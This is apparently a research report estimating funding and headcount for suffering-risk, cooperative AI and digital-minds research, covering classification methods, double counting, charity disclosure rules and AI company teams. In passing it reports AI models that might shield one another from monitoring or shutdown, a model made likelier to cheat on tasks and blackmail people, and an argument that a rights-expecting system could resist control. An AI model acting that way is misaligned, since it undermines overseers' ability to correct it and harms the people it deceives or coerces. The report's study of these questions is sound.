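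Conitzer's lab is easy to classify by content. It develops game theory and decision theory for AI agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) describes the aim as avoiding "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". In a typical experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before each game, they told the model how similar it was to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. Many of the models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice they did.

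The lab's motive is less clear, because funders and researchers can have different ones. Kundu and colleagues present their work as a way to help AI agents reach outcomes that benefit everyone. Macroscopic, which helps fund the lab, supports cooperative AI to reduce existential risks from conflict, according to the EA Forum, and that is close to CLR's main worry. Macroscopic's profile on the job site Idealist doesn't support classifying it as a suffering-risk funder. The profile lists cooperative AI and AI welfare as parts of its work on artificial intelligence, and doesn't mention suffering risks as a separate area. An estimator who classified Macroscopic that way anyway could also move CAIF's $2.2 million for 2024 to suffering risks, because CAIF's money comes from Macroscopic too. The suffering-risk total would then rise from $3.1 million to $5.3 million, and explicit cooperative AI would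 lose most of its documented spending.

The lab is part of a university computer science department, so a list of AI safety organizations will include it only if the compiler looks for groups within universities. McAleese did, and listed the lab under Conitzer's name.

The third case is *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which tests whether AI models act as if other models' welfare matters. In one test, a model shares a computing queue with another agent, which can't make progress unless the model gives up some of its own places. In another, a reviewer insults the work of an agent that the model manages, and the researchers check whether the model comforts the agent. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted considerately 38% of the time, and the other four models did so 27–32% of the time.

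There are two reasons for the study. Models that care about each other might protect each other from monitoring or shutdown, which would make them harder to control. And if models have welfare, how they treat each other matters, especially as they begin to interact more with other models than with people. It is unclear whether the study meets the narrow test for digital-minds research. If everyone agreed that machines could never be conscious, the second reason would no longer apply, but the study could go ahead because models that protect each other would still be a safety problem.

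The study's content also overlaps with cooperative AI. In a resource-sharing test, Claude helped a GPT model labeled as Claude 51% of the time, but helped a Claude model labeled as GPT only 15% of the time. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that most models cooperate more with a player that appears similar to them. Sorting research by content could easily put the two studies in the same category, but sorting by motive would separate them.

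The study is Anthropic's if work is sorted by host, because Anthropic's fellowship program paid for it. McAleese counts all of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, which is research on what happens inside models, but Cassel and colleagues measured only how models behave.

| | By motive | By content | By host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR | Suffering risk | Partly cooperative AI, partly alignment | Suffering risk |
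| Conitzer's lab | Cooperative AI, or conflict risks if the funder's motive decides | Cooperative AI | University computer science |
| Study of how models treat each other | AI safety and digital minds | Digital minds and cooperative AI | AI company |

Suffering-risk research looks largest when work is sorted by motive, because people in the field define it by what they want to prevent. Sorting by content adds most to cooperative AI, which then includes part of CLR's work. Sorting by host organization shrinks digital-minds research most. Of its estimated 21 to 46 FTEs, only the 6 to 12 at Eleos AI and the Sentience Institute, and some at newer groups, clearly work for specialist organizations. The others are at places such as Rethink Priorities, which a count by host would put in a broader category.

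These labels may change. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Caviola and colleagues to make "inter-AI morality" a field of its own. If researchers adopt the name, a future survey could list dozens of researchers in the new field, even though earlier surveys had already counted most of them under other names.

### How the general surveys decide

The 2025 *Shallow Review* sorts mostly by content. According to its *Methodology* page, similar methods, similar aims or social ties can hold a research agenda together. These roughly correspond to content, motive and host. The reviewers organized the 2025 agendas less around prominent people and more around types of solution. The 2024 edition gave FTE estimates for CLR and for Conitzer's lab, but the 2025 edition spreads their researchers across several subjects. The 2025 edition also has a new section for AI companies, so the same Anthropic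 paper can appear there and under its subject.

The reviewers deliberately let people and papers appear under more than one heading. This helps readers find everyone working on a subject, but adding up the FTE estimates, including those under the two headings closest to cooperative AI, risks counting the same people more than once.

The review covers only technical work on the safety of very advanced AI. It leaves out policy, strategy and AI rights, which excludes most digital-minds research. The reviewers collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, and links from newsletters and conferences. They kept around 800 of more than 3,000 links. This search could easily have missed some cooperative AI work, such as a game theory paper about AI agents that used none of those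 phrases. The reviewers warn readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

The 2025 edition has no heading for suffering-risk research. It lists CLR with OpenAI and Anthropic under the training of AI personas, and readers can't tell how much of that work is motivated by suffering risks. The edition also stopped collating public funding figures. It names funders for many agendas but doesn't update the $1.3 million that the 2024 edition listed for CLR.

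In McAleese's tables, by contrast, each row has one category and one FTE figure, so the rows add up to a total without counting anyone twice, apart from the odd duplicate entry. But the tables omit an organization's secondary subjects, so CLR isn't counted under multi-agent alignment, and Rethink Priorities isn't counted under digital minds. McAleese did divide a few organizations between the two tables. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has 5 FTEs in the technical table and 20 in the other. Splitting CLR in the same way would raise the cooperative AI figure by at most the 5 FTEs that McAleese gave CLR.

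### The Carnegie Mellon money

Overlaps in funding are easier to correct than overlaps in subject matter, if someone can trace the payments. Two large grants to Conitzer's lab, for example, may include the same money. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, Macroscopic's predecessor committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon in September 2021 to help establish the lab. CAIF lists a $500,000 grant for the same purpose, starting the same year. Macroscopic also funds CAIF, so the $500,000 could be part of the $3 million.

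The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* page describes the $500,000 as the foundation's own first major grant and adds that another $3 million would come from Macroscopic's predecessor. The lab was therefore due to receive $3.5 million.

The double counting happens one step earlier. In May 2021 the same funder had committed $15 million to CAIF, and CAIF almost certainly used some of it for the lab. An estimator who adds all three announcements gets

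$15M + $3M + $0.5M = $18.5M

but the funder committed only $18 million, because the $500,000 is already part of the $15 million. The correction is to subtract the shared part:

$18.5M − $0.5M = $18M

The lab was promised $3.5 million, while Macroscopic promised a total of $18 million to cooperative AI in 2021.

The overlap is harder to notice because the funder has changed its name twice. It was the Center for Emerging Risk Research until July 2022, then Polaris Ventures, then Macroscopic. CAIF's announcement mistakenly calls it the "Center on Emerging Risk Research", so a database that matches funders by name could count it as four donors. The acknowledgments in *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models that Conitzer co-wrote, give all three correct names.

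That paper and the one by Kundu and colleagues both acknowledge funding from CAIF, Macroscopic and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn. If all three funders listed the papers they had supported, each paper would appear three times, and two of those entries would be for money that originally came from Macroscopic.

The low estimate for cooperative AI, about $2 million for 2024, includes only CAIF's total, so it leaves out the $3 million that went directly to Carnegie Mellon. If that money was spread over five years, which is a guess, it would add $0.6 million a year. With CAIF's grant, the lab would have about $0.7 million a year, nearly enough for the eight people McAleese counted there if each costs $100,000.

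Joint funding calls can cause much larger errors. Five organizations backed the $10 million call on multi-agent safety that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in 2026. If each reported the full amount as its own, adding up the funders' reports would give $50 million.

### Correcting a total for three agendas

With three overlapping lists, subtracting the shared parts removes too much. A project on all three lists enters the sum three times, and subtracting the overlap of each pair takes it out three times, so the estimator has to put it back once:

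total = S + C + D − (S and C) − (S and D) − (C and D) + (S, C and D)

Here S, C and D are the amounts on the lists for suffering risks, cooperative AI and digital minds. Suppose that the three fields consist of these invented projects:

| Invented project | Cost | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Why rivals carry out threats | $2.0M | S |
| Markets run by AI agents | $3.0M | C |
| Tests for machine consciousness | $2.0M | D |
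| Preventing spite in bargaining | $1.2M | S and C |
| Suffering in simulated minds | $0.6M | S and D |
| How AI agents treat each other | $0.8M | C and D |
| Joint summer school | $0.3M | S, C and D |

The lists come to $4.1 million for suffering risks, $5.3 million for cooperative AI and $3.7 million for digital minds, or $13.1 million together. The overlaps are $1.5 million between S and C, $0.9 million between S and D, and $1.1 million between C and D, each including the summer school. That gives

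$13.1M − $1.5M − $0.9M − $1.1M + $0.3M = $9.9M

which is what the seven projects actually cost. Adding the lists without the correction overstates the total by about a third.

In the real accounts, the known overlap is much smaller. It is CAIF's grant of about $94,000 to CLR for research on spite. Even if the whole grant were counted in 2024, it would be less than 2% of the $5.3 million that CLR, the Center for Reducing Suffering and CAIF together spent that year. Sorting by content would make the overlap much bigger, because it would include the part of CLR's own budget that pays for work on bargaining.

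### Fractions or single labels

An estimator can avoid the correction by giving each project one label or by dividing its cost among the agendas it serves. The table shows both methods for the invented projects. Under the first method, the summer school and the work on spite are labeled cooperative AI, and the other two shared projects are labeled digital minds. Under the second, the cost of each shared project is split equally among its agendas.

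| Method | Suffering risk | Cooperative AI | Digital minds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount on every list | $4.1M | $5.3M | $3.7M | $13.1M |
| One label per project | $2.0M | $4.5M | $3.4M | $9.9M |
| Equal fractions | $3.0M | $4.1M | $2.8M | $9.9M |

Single labels are quick to assign, and other people can check them. McAleese could hardly have worked out how the staff of more than 100 organizations divide their time. In a large field, many labeling mistakes cancel out because each category gains roughly as much work as it loses. That is less likely in a field with 14 known staff, and some of the mistakes go in the same direction. In the example, every shared project is counted outside suffering-risk research because the content of that research usually has another name. A project on spite looks like cooperative AI to anyone who doesn't know why the funder paid for it.

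Dividing such work into fractions keeps some of it in the count. This suits organizations whose staff divide their time, as those at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy do between animals and AI, but the right fractions are hard to find. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that CAIF researchers organized, lists six sources of support for one of its authors, Christian Schroeder de Witt, including two British government grants, CAIF, OpenAI and a Swiss defense research body. The acknowledgments don't specify how much each one paid or for which work, so assigning each a sixth of his time would give a false impression of precision.

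Funders' databases often don't show how to divide a grant between categories. Good Ventures lists one scholarship grant from March 2020 under both global catastrophic risks and risks from advanced AI, with a single amount of $593,540. Adding the totals for the two topics counts the grant twice, and splitting it in half would be arbitrary because risks from AI are a kind of global catastrophic risk.

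Counting shared projects as fractions can also understate how much work a problem receives. If researchers learn about both safety and welfare from one experiment, each group gets the full result. Someone who wants to know how neglected suffering risks are should therefore count a shared project in full if all of it bears on suffering risks, which makes $4.1 million the best figure in the example. Someone who wants to add the three agendas together, or calculate their share of AI safety funding, needs fractions or single labels. The difference between $2.0 million and $4.1 million hardly matters on the 80,000 Hours scale, but using the higher figure makes the field look about twice as large.

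## Unpublished grants, anonymous donors and multi-year commitments

Macroscopic, which funds all three fields, gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, but nobody has published how much went to each field. At most about three-quarters could have gone to the three fields together, and the real share is probably much lower. Published figures for Coefficient Giving, Longview and individual donors have similar gaps. Recipients' accounts fill some of these gaps, but they come out late and often don't name the donors.

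### Macroscopic's $30 million

Manifund took its $30 million figure from the EA Forum's wiki entry on Macroscopic, last edited in April 2026, so the two count as one source. The entry lists four past recipients, without amounts: the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the Institute for Law and AI, and New York University's program on the minds of animals and AI systems.

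Manifund counts the whole $30 million as AI safety money, which is probably too much. Macroscopic's job advertisement *Operations manager, finance and compliance* lists three areas of work: artificial intelligence, the risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors, and animal welfare. Data from the Swiss commercial register also list reducing animal suffering as one of Macroscopic's purposes. Nothing in the wiki entry suggests that its total excludes any of these causes.

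The $100 million for 2026 covers investments as well as grants, although Granted AI lists the full amount as grants. According to the advertisement, Macroscopic is deploying "up to $100M this year in grants and investments", and its profile on Idealist uses nearly the same words. An investment buys part of a company, so the money may come back with a profit. For example, Macroscopic invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, which few people would call a donation to AI safety. If half of the $100 million goes into investments, at most $50 million is left for grants.

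This hardly affects the total for AI safety. If Macroscopic's grants stayed at $30 million in 2026, Manifund's forecast for all funders would fall by less than 4%. But for the three small agendas, Macroscopic's choices could matter more than those of any other funder. The table compares what is known about Macroscopic's 2025 funding with the upper end of the narrow cost estimate for each field.

| | Macroscopic's funding in 2025 | Highest estimate of the field's yearly cost |
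|---|---|---|
| Suffering risks | Funds CLR, amount unknown | $7M |
| Cooperative AI | About $2.9M, inferred from CAIF's accounts | $6M |
| Digital minds | Co-funded a call for proposals, amount unknown | $10M |
| **Total** | **At least $2.9M** | **$23M** |

Between 10% and 77% of the $30 million could therefore have gone to the three agendas. To reach 77%, Macroscopic would have had to fund all three fields by itself, but the Center for Reducing Suffering relies on gifts from individuals, and Longview and The Navigation Fund also support digital-minds research. Still, 77% isn't a strict limit, because a grant awarded in 2025 may cover several years of work.

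Estimating Macroscopic's giving from its assets is no substitute for a list of its grants, because the assets fluctuate widely. According to the edit history of the same EA Forum entry, they were around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021, $550 million that September and $200 million in July 2022. The $550 million was mostly in assets that are hard to sell. Assuming that Macroscopic gives away 5% of its assets each year would put its annual giving at $27.5 million in September 2021 and $10 million ten months later.

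### Money that other funders don't itemize

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants but hasn't disclosed a total for the rest. It gave around $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Its public lists for AI and other catastrophic risks add up to $409 million, so its unpublished AI safety grants can't have exceeded about $590 million. That limit is far too high to be useful, because Coefficient also spends heavily on other causes, such as global health.

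Coefficient Giving expects its global catastrophic risks team to direct about $1 billion in 2026, including grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. At a steady pace, the team would have awarded about $830 million by November 1, when the public lists showed $287 million. The difference of more than $500 million could consist of biosecurity grants, private grants, grants Coefficient hadn't yet published and grants it hadn't yet made, but outsiders can't tell how much belongs to each.

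Longview's money is harder to trace because much of it comes directly from the donors it advises. A donor might pay a grant through a foundation, which may have to disclose it, or from a personal bank account, which leaves no public record except in the recipient's income. Longview doesn't itemize the $60 million it directed in 2025. Five percent of that would be $3 million, which equals the low estimate for the whole digital-minds field.

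Joint programs also make funding harder to estimate. zdgroff announced the Digital Sentience Consortium without saying what share of the money came from Macroscopic and each of its two partners, so even someone who knew the total wouldn't know how much of it to subtract from Macroscopic's $30 million.

### What charities have to disclose

The rules vary by country and type of organization. The table lists the main ones for the countries where these funders and charities are based.

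| | Accounts | Grants made | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Associations and foundations generally don't have to publish them | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish |
| England and Wales | Public for all but small charities | Larger grants to institutions usually appear in the accounts | Usually unnamed, but accounts include totals for gifts from related parties |
| Germany | No general duty for associations and foundations; charitable companies file accounts | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish, except for some large donors to groups that lobby parliament |
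| United States | Public tax returns for most nonprofits | Tax returns list most grants above $5,000 to American organizations | Public charities can withhold names; private foundations can't |

Macroscopic is a Swiss association, so it can keep its grants private. Its entry in the commercial register lists its purpose and who may sign for it, but not its finances. Some of the money it gives to a British charity will appear in that charity's accounts, while money it gives to a German association may never be publicly reported.

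Organizations sometimes have to disclose more abroad than at home. The German parliament's lobbying register, for example, includes the *2025 Audited Financial Statements* of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The institute received $45.2 million in contributions that year, but its statement of income doesn't name the donors. It ended the year with net assets of only $4.3 million, so most of the $665 million gift it received in 2021 is no longer on its books. It may have spent the money or moved it to one of the related organizations mentioned in its balance sheet. If it moved the money, some of the $45.2 million could come from the 2021 gift, and counting both amounts as donations to AI safety would count that portion twice.

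### Late accounts

Charities in England and Wales have ten months after the end of their financial year to file. For example, the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Kawthar Foundation* shows that this charity, which has no connection to AI, filed its accounts for the year to April 5, 2025 on February 25, 2026, 20 days late.

When a year's figures are missing, the register keeps displaying the last ones it has, with a warning. For example, the Charity Commission's *Polish Resistance (AK) Foundation* shows income and spending for 2022 next to a notice that the charity's reporting is 347 days overdue. Anyone who copies the figures without the notice could easily mistake them for recent ones.

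Public figures can be almost two years old even when charities file on time. CLR and CAIF had until October 31, 2026 to file their 2025 accounts with the Charity Commission, so the day before, the newest figures on the charity register could still have been for a year that ended 22 months earlier. CAIF is also a company, and companies have only nine months after their year ends to file. A listing of company records, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, shows that it has filed accounts for 2025, so both registers are worth checking. American nonprofits whose year ends in December have to file their tax returns by mid-May, but can get an extension to mid-November.

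### Reconciling one organization's income

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) income for 2024 can be checked from both the recipient's side and the funder's. CAIF announced Macroscopic's $15 million commitment in 2021, so an estimator who looks at the funder's side and sorts grants by announcement date will find nothing for 2024.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for that year contain the missing payment, but in two separate places. The notes list £2,360,012 of income under "Grants", without a donor. The trustees' report mentions $3.0 million from Macroscopic, the 2024 installment of a four-year commitment. Dividing one by the other gives

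$3.0M ÷ £2.36M = $1.27 per pound

which is close to the average exchange rate for 2024. The two figures are therefore the same money, and it made up all of CAIF's grant income. Events and other sources brought in just £8,165.

The same method gives a rough figure for 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for 2023 put the four-year commitment at £8.95 million. Assuming that the grants CAIF recorded in late 2022 were the first installment, the sums are

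£2.42M + £1.95M + £2.36M = £6.73M

£8.95M − £6.73M = £2.22M

The remainder is about the same size as the earlier installments, so it was probably the payment for 2025. It would be worth about $2.9 million, the figure in the table of Macroscopic's funding. Exchange-rate changes could alter that value by a few hundred thousand dollars.

The note on related parties in CAIF's accounts doesn't show Macroscopic's role. It reports no related-party transactions, although Ruairi Donnelly, the president of Macroscopic's board, was a CAIF trustee throughout 2024. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because sharing a trustee doesn't automatically make two organizations related parties.

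Most of Macroscopic's other grants from 2024 are harder to find. Granted AI puts Macroscopic's grants that year at about $10 million, though the site's error about the $100 million is a reason for caution. CAIF received $3.0 million, and New York University received $1 million. CLR's income from all sources was about $2.9 million. Even if all of that came from Macroscopic, about $3 million of the $10 million went to other recipients.

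CLR's accounts also contain money that no list of funders would show. Macroscopic was already funding CLR in 2022, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022), and CLR had advised it on grants. But in 2024 CLR also received donations transferred from the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity where CLR began as a project, which was closing down (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2024). The original donors may have given that money years before. It counts as income for CLR in 2024, and an estimator who also counted it as income for the Swiss charity would count it twice.

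### How to date $15 million

Yearly figures for Macroscopic's $15 million commitment to CAIF differ greatly depending on which years an estimator assigns the money to. The table converts pounds at $1.26 throughout. In the last two rows, the 2022 figures cover only July to December.

| Counted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the funder announced it | $15M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
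| Evenly over ten years | $1.5M | $1.5M | $1.5M | $1.5M |
| When CAIF recorded income | No figure | $3.1M | $2.5M | $3.0M |
| When CAIF paid money out | No figure | $0.1M | $1.0M | $2.5M |

Funding for cooperative AI peaked in 2021 and then vanished if dated by announcement, but started near zero and grew quickly if dated by payment. The dating method also changes the field's share of AI safety funding. Three large funds gave AI safety roughly $80 million in 2023. CAIF's payments that year were about 1% of that amount. Spreading the $15 million commitment evenly over ten years would give 2%, and mistakenly counting it all as one year's spending would give 19%.

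Payments are the best measure of neglectedness because they show how much work is going on now. Announcements are more useful for studying what interests funders. If the recipient publishes no accounts, spreading a commitment evenly over several years is a reasonable fallback, but the estimator has to guess the number of years. A guess of ten years for CAIF would have understated its 2024 spending, which was $2.5 million.

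EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* calls the $15 million both a grant and an endowment. The second term can mislead, because an endowment normally keeps its capital and spends only the returns, while CAIF has been spending the capital.

New York University's center for the study of minds has an endowment. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program's *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* reports that The Navigation Fund gave $5 million and Macroscopic gave $1 million, both in May 2024. If the university spends 4% a year, a common rate for endowments, the center gets $240,000 annually. Counting the full $6 million in 2024 would make the center's funding look twice as large as the low estimate for all digital-minds research.

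Even a column labeled with a single year may cover a different period. The Charity Commission lists CLR's first accounts under December 31, 2022, but they begin in July 2021. The £3.38 million of income in that column therefore covers almost 18 months and works out to about £2.3 million a year. On a yearly basis, CLR's income rose by about a third in 2023, to £3.04 million, although the unadjusted totals show a drop. It then fell in 2024.

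Planned giving may also arrive late. Coefficient says its biggest constraint is people rather than money, and each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. At $10 million each, distributing the planned $1 billion would take 100 grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that millions of dollars may sit in an account for another year if a funder has too few grantmakers. One commenter found this puzzling and claimed to know five organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Either way, estimates should include planned money only after it has been granted.

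### Reasons for privacy and what it costs

Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. A known donor may get hundreds of requests for money, and some people don't want their wealth to be public. AI safety donors also risk political attacks, as when David Sacks cited research that added up their giving. Donors to digital-minds research may worry about ridicule, since many people find the idea of suffering computers absurd.

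Recipients sometimes want privacy more than donors do. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues mention 52 grantees who asked the fund not to write about them publicly. Their grants totalled $1.41 million and averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all the grants the fund paid. One explanation suggested in the comments on the report was that some people don't want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism or existential risk. That seems most understandable for people early in their careers, who may later apply for jobs where the connection could hurt them.

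A reader asked whether a fund should ever insist on publishing a grant for accountability. The case for insisting is stronger for large grants. Someone who gets $27,000 to study for a few months has little power over a field, but a funder that pays for most of a field can decide which questions its researchers work on. Other donors need to know how much the field depends on that funder. Otherwise, they might leave a charity short of money because they assume a rich funder will cover its costs, or give to one that already has more than it can use.

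Secrecy also distorts estimates more in small fields. The 52 private grants made up 11% of the money the Long-Term Future Fund recommended, and leaving them out would barely change a total for AI safety. But together they came to $1.41 million, which is 11 times the usual yearly budget of the Center for Reducing Suffering. If a few private grants of that size went to suffering-risk research, a count based on public records could miss half the field's funding.

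Funders could prevent most of these errors without naming anyone. Bergal and colleagues published the number and total value of the private grants, so an estimator can include the money without knowing who received it. Macroscopic and Longview could do the same by publishing one yearly total for each cause. In a field with only two or three organizations, a yearly total might still reveal who got the money, but a total covering several years would make it harder to guess.

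## Research inside AI companies

AI companies pay their own researchers to work on safety, AI welfare and cooperation between AI agents, but published funding totals include hardly any of this money. The main estimate, by McAleese, is $32 million a year for safety teams at four companies around 2023. No company seems to have published the size or budget of a team working on suffering risk, cooperative AI or digital minds. Anthropic has a model-welfare team and Google DeepMind has people working on multi-agent safety, but no company appears to name suffering risk as a research aim.

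### Why the usual counts miss it

A funder-side count misses this work because companies pay their own staff directly rather than through grants. A recipient-side count requires each research group's budget, but company accounts don't separate safety teams from other research. McAleese estimated DeepMind's total expenses at about $1 billion a year and its safety team's at $1.6 million to $15 million. At no more than 1.5% of the total, the team could have doubled without noticeably changing the accounts.

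Some projects involve both companies and nonprofits. Eleos works with Anthropic to interview its model Claude about Claude's preferences and well-being, according to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Eleos's published total includes its spending on this work, but no count includes Anthropic's staff time and computing power. Anthropic writes in *Exploring model welfare* that it also supported an early project that led to a report on AI welfare by David Chalmers and other experts. If such support is financial, it can appear in the recipient's accounts, so an estimator who adds company spending to nonprofit budgets may count it twice.

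### McAleese's estimate for four companies

McAleese estimated what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits, multiplying the median salary at each company by the usual overhead factor of about 2. McAleese took total staff numbers from LinkedIn and guessed how many of those people worked on safety. The last column of the table shows the technical safety staff that McAleese listed for the same companies in September 2025. Conjecture is a small AI startup founded in 2022.

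| | All staff, about 2023 | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Cost of team | Safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15M | 30 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20M | 15 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32M | 40 |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5M | 10 |
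| **Total** | | **25–95** | | | **$32M** | **95** |

Taking the middle of each team's range gives nearly the same total:

(12.5 × $0.4M) + (12.5 × $0.6M) + (25 × $0.6M) + (10 × $0.3M) = $30.5M

Anthropic's cost per person looks like a mistake, since twice $360,000 is $720,000. Correcting it would add $3 million for a team of 25.

McAleese gave a range of $19 million to $54 million for the total. The four low figures add up to only $12 million, and the four high ones to $73 million. The published range is narrower because the four guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all too low if their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because someone who defines "safety researcher" too strictly at one company will probably do so at all of them.

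McAleese's 2025 table lists 95 technical safety staff at the four companies, the top of the earlier range. At the old cost per person, they would cost $48 million a year. The 2025 tables also include five people at Meta and ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind. They list no governance staff for Anthropic, although a reader had pointed out that it made little sense to include some leading companies and not others.

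Even 95 may be far too low. The 2025 *Shallow Review* guessed that more than 100 full-time equivalents worked on safeguards such as filters that stop a model from giving dangerous answers, and named most of the big AI companies as the funders. Whether these people belong in the total is debatable, because a company needs such filters to sell its product. McAleese also considered the $32 million conservative, because companies like OpenAI probably spend much more on computing power than the nonprofits used to calculate the overhead factor.

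### Staff who work on AI welfare

Anthropic's welfare work began with one person, Kyle Fish, a co-founder of Eleos. He joined the company's alignment science team in mid-September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. 80,000 Hours describes him as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on the welfare of AI systems.

Anthropic then set up a model-welfare program and advertised for another researcher (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare*). Possible projects included making models' reports about themselves more reliable, looking inside models for features that might matter for welfare, and letting models end distressing conversations. The new researcher would also help expand the welfare assessments in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. By June 2026, MATS's page *Kyle Fish* gave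 his title as "Model Welfare Lead". That title suggests at least two people work on model welfare there, but the exact number isn't public.

It's also unclear how much of their time goes to welfare. Fish's MATS page lists his areas of focus as control, model organisms, red-teaming, and scheming and deception, which are all safety subjects. Other Anthropic staff do research that matters for welfare. The company's interpretability team found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does, as *The Digital Minds Newsletter* reported in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on tasks and blackmail people. Counting only the welfare team would miss this study, but a narrow count of digital-minds research should probably leave it out anyway, because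 Anthropic would want to know what makes its models blackmail people even if everyone agreed that the models felt nothing.

Google DeepMind's best-known appointment in this area is only partly about digital minds. The philosopher Henry Shevlin was due to start there in May 2026 while continuing to teach and do research part time at Cambridge, according to Outlook Business' *Who is Henry Shevlin?*. Shevlin's résumé (2026) describes the DeepMind job as covering machine minds, relationships between people and AI, and human flourishing alongside very capable AI. If Shevlin works there four days a week and divides the time equally among the three subjects, the job adds about 0.27 FTE to digital-minds research. McAleese also counts the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Shevlin holds the Cambridge post, so adding its staff to DeepMind's could count Shevlin twice.

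Other industry leaders oppose such work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft AI, thinks that AI systems are not conscious and that companies shouldn't train them to believe they might be. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that a system that expects rights could be impossible to control, and he criticizes Anthropic for telling Claude that its moral status is uncertain. Research supporting this view would count as digital-minds research, like other skeptical work, but an executive's essay isn't evidence that a company employs anyone to study the subject.

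### What a team of five would change

Suppose the companies together have five full-time welfare researchers who cost $600,000 each. That figure is not too high, since Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, which comes to $630,000 to $680,000 when doubled to cover overhead. It also excludes the company shares that employees receive. The table shows how much teams of different sizes would add to the estimated $2.8 million to $10.1 million for digital-minds research outside the companies, and compares their cost with the $566 million that large funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

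| Welfare researchers | Cost per year | Added to digital minds | Compared with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2M | 12–43% | 0.2% |
| 5 | $3.0M | 30–107% | 0.5% |
| 10 | $6.0M | 59–214% | 1.1% |

Adding five company researchers could therefore double the field's spending, which Birnbaum guesses is in the "low millions", while barely changing spending on AI safety as a whole. The headcount would change much less than the spending, because a company researcher costs several times as much as a university philosopher. Five more people would add 11% to 24% to the estimated 21 to 46 staff outside the companies.

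A donor who wants to know how many people are thinking about digital minds should count company staff. But company money can't replace grants in most of the field. Anthropic, for example, pays for research on its own models and is unlikely to fund a study of whether governments should restrict how companies treat AI systems.

### Multi-agent safety

Google DeepMind has the clearest record of in-house research on how AI agents interact. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all then at the company, argue that human-level AI may first appear as a network of limited agents with complementary skills rather than as a single powerful system. In that case, making each agent safe would not be enough. They propose confining agents to virtual economies that have controlled links to the outside world and use market rules, reputation systems and audits to limit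 the harm a group of agents could do.

Author lists are a poor guide to working time, though. If each of the five spent two months on the paper, it took 0.8 FTE. Two of the five, Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also appear in the *Shallow Review* under multi-agent headings that the narrow count of cooperative AI leaves out.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that DeepMind also has a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team. The team doesn't describe itself as working on safety, although some of its research is probably relevant. DeepMind researchers also developed Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing whether AI agents cooperate. Besides backing the $10 million call for outside researchers, DeepMind has studied "AI Agent Traps", the ways a hostile environment can exploit an agent.

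Nobody has published a headcount for this work. At McAleese's figure of $400,000 per person, ten people would cost $4 million. That would add 67% to 200% to the narrow estimate for cooperative AI ($2 million to $6 million), but only 7% to 16% to the wide estimate ($25 million to $59 million). The wide estimate is the better comparison if most of the ten are game theorists who don't think of their work as safety research.

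Anthropic's contribution is harder to separate from its welfare research because the study by Cassel and colleagues belongs to both. Two of the study's three authors were in Anthropic's fellowship program, so a count of permanent staff would include at most one of the three. Senior people at Anthropic and DeepMind have also served on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. Delaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies' leaders care more about multi-agent risks than their publications suggest, though serving on a board takes little time.

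### Suffering risks

No AI company is known to have a team or program for suffering risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and how automated AI research could make all three worse, but not suffering risks. Delaney and colleagues sorted company safety research into 11 approaches, none of which is about preventing extreme suffering.

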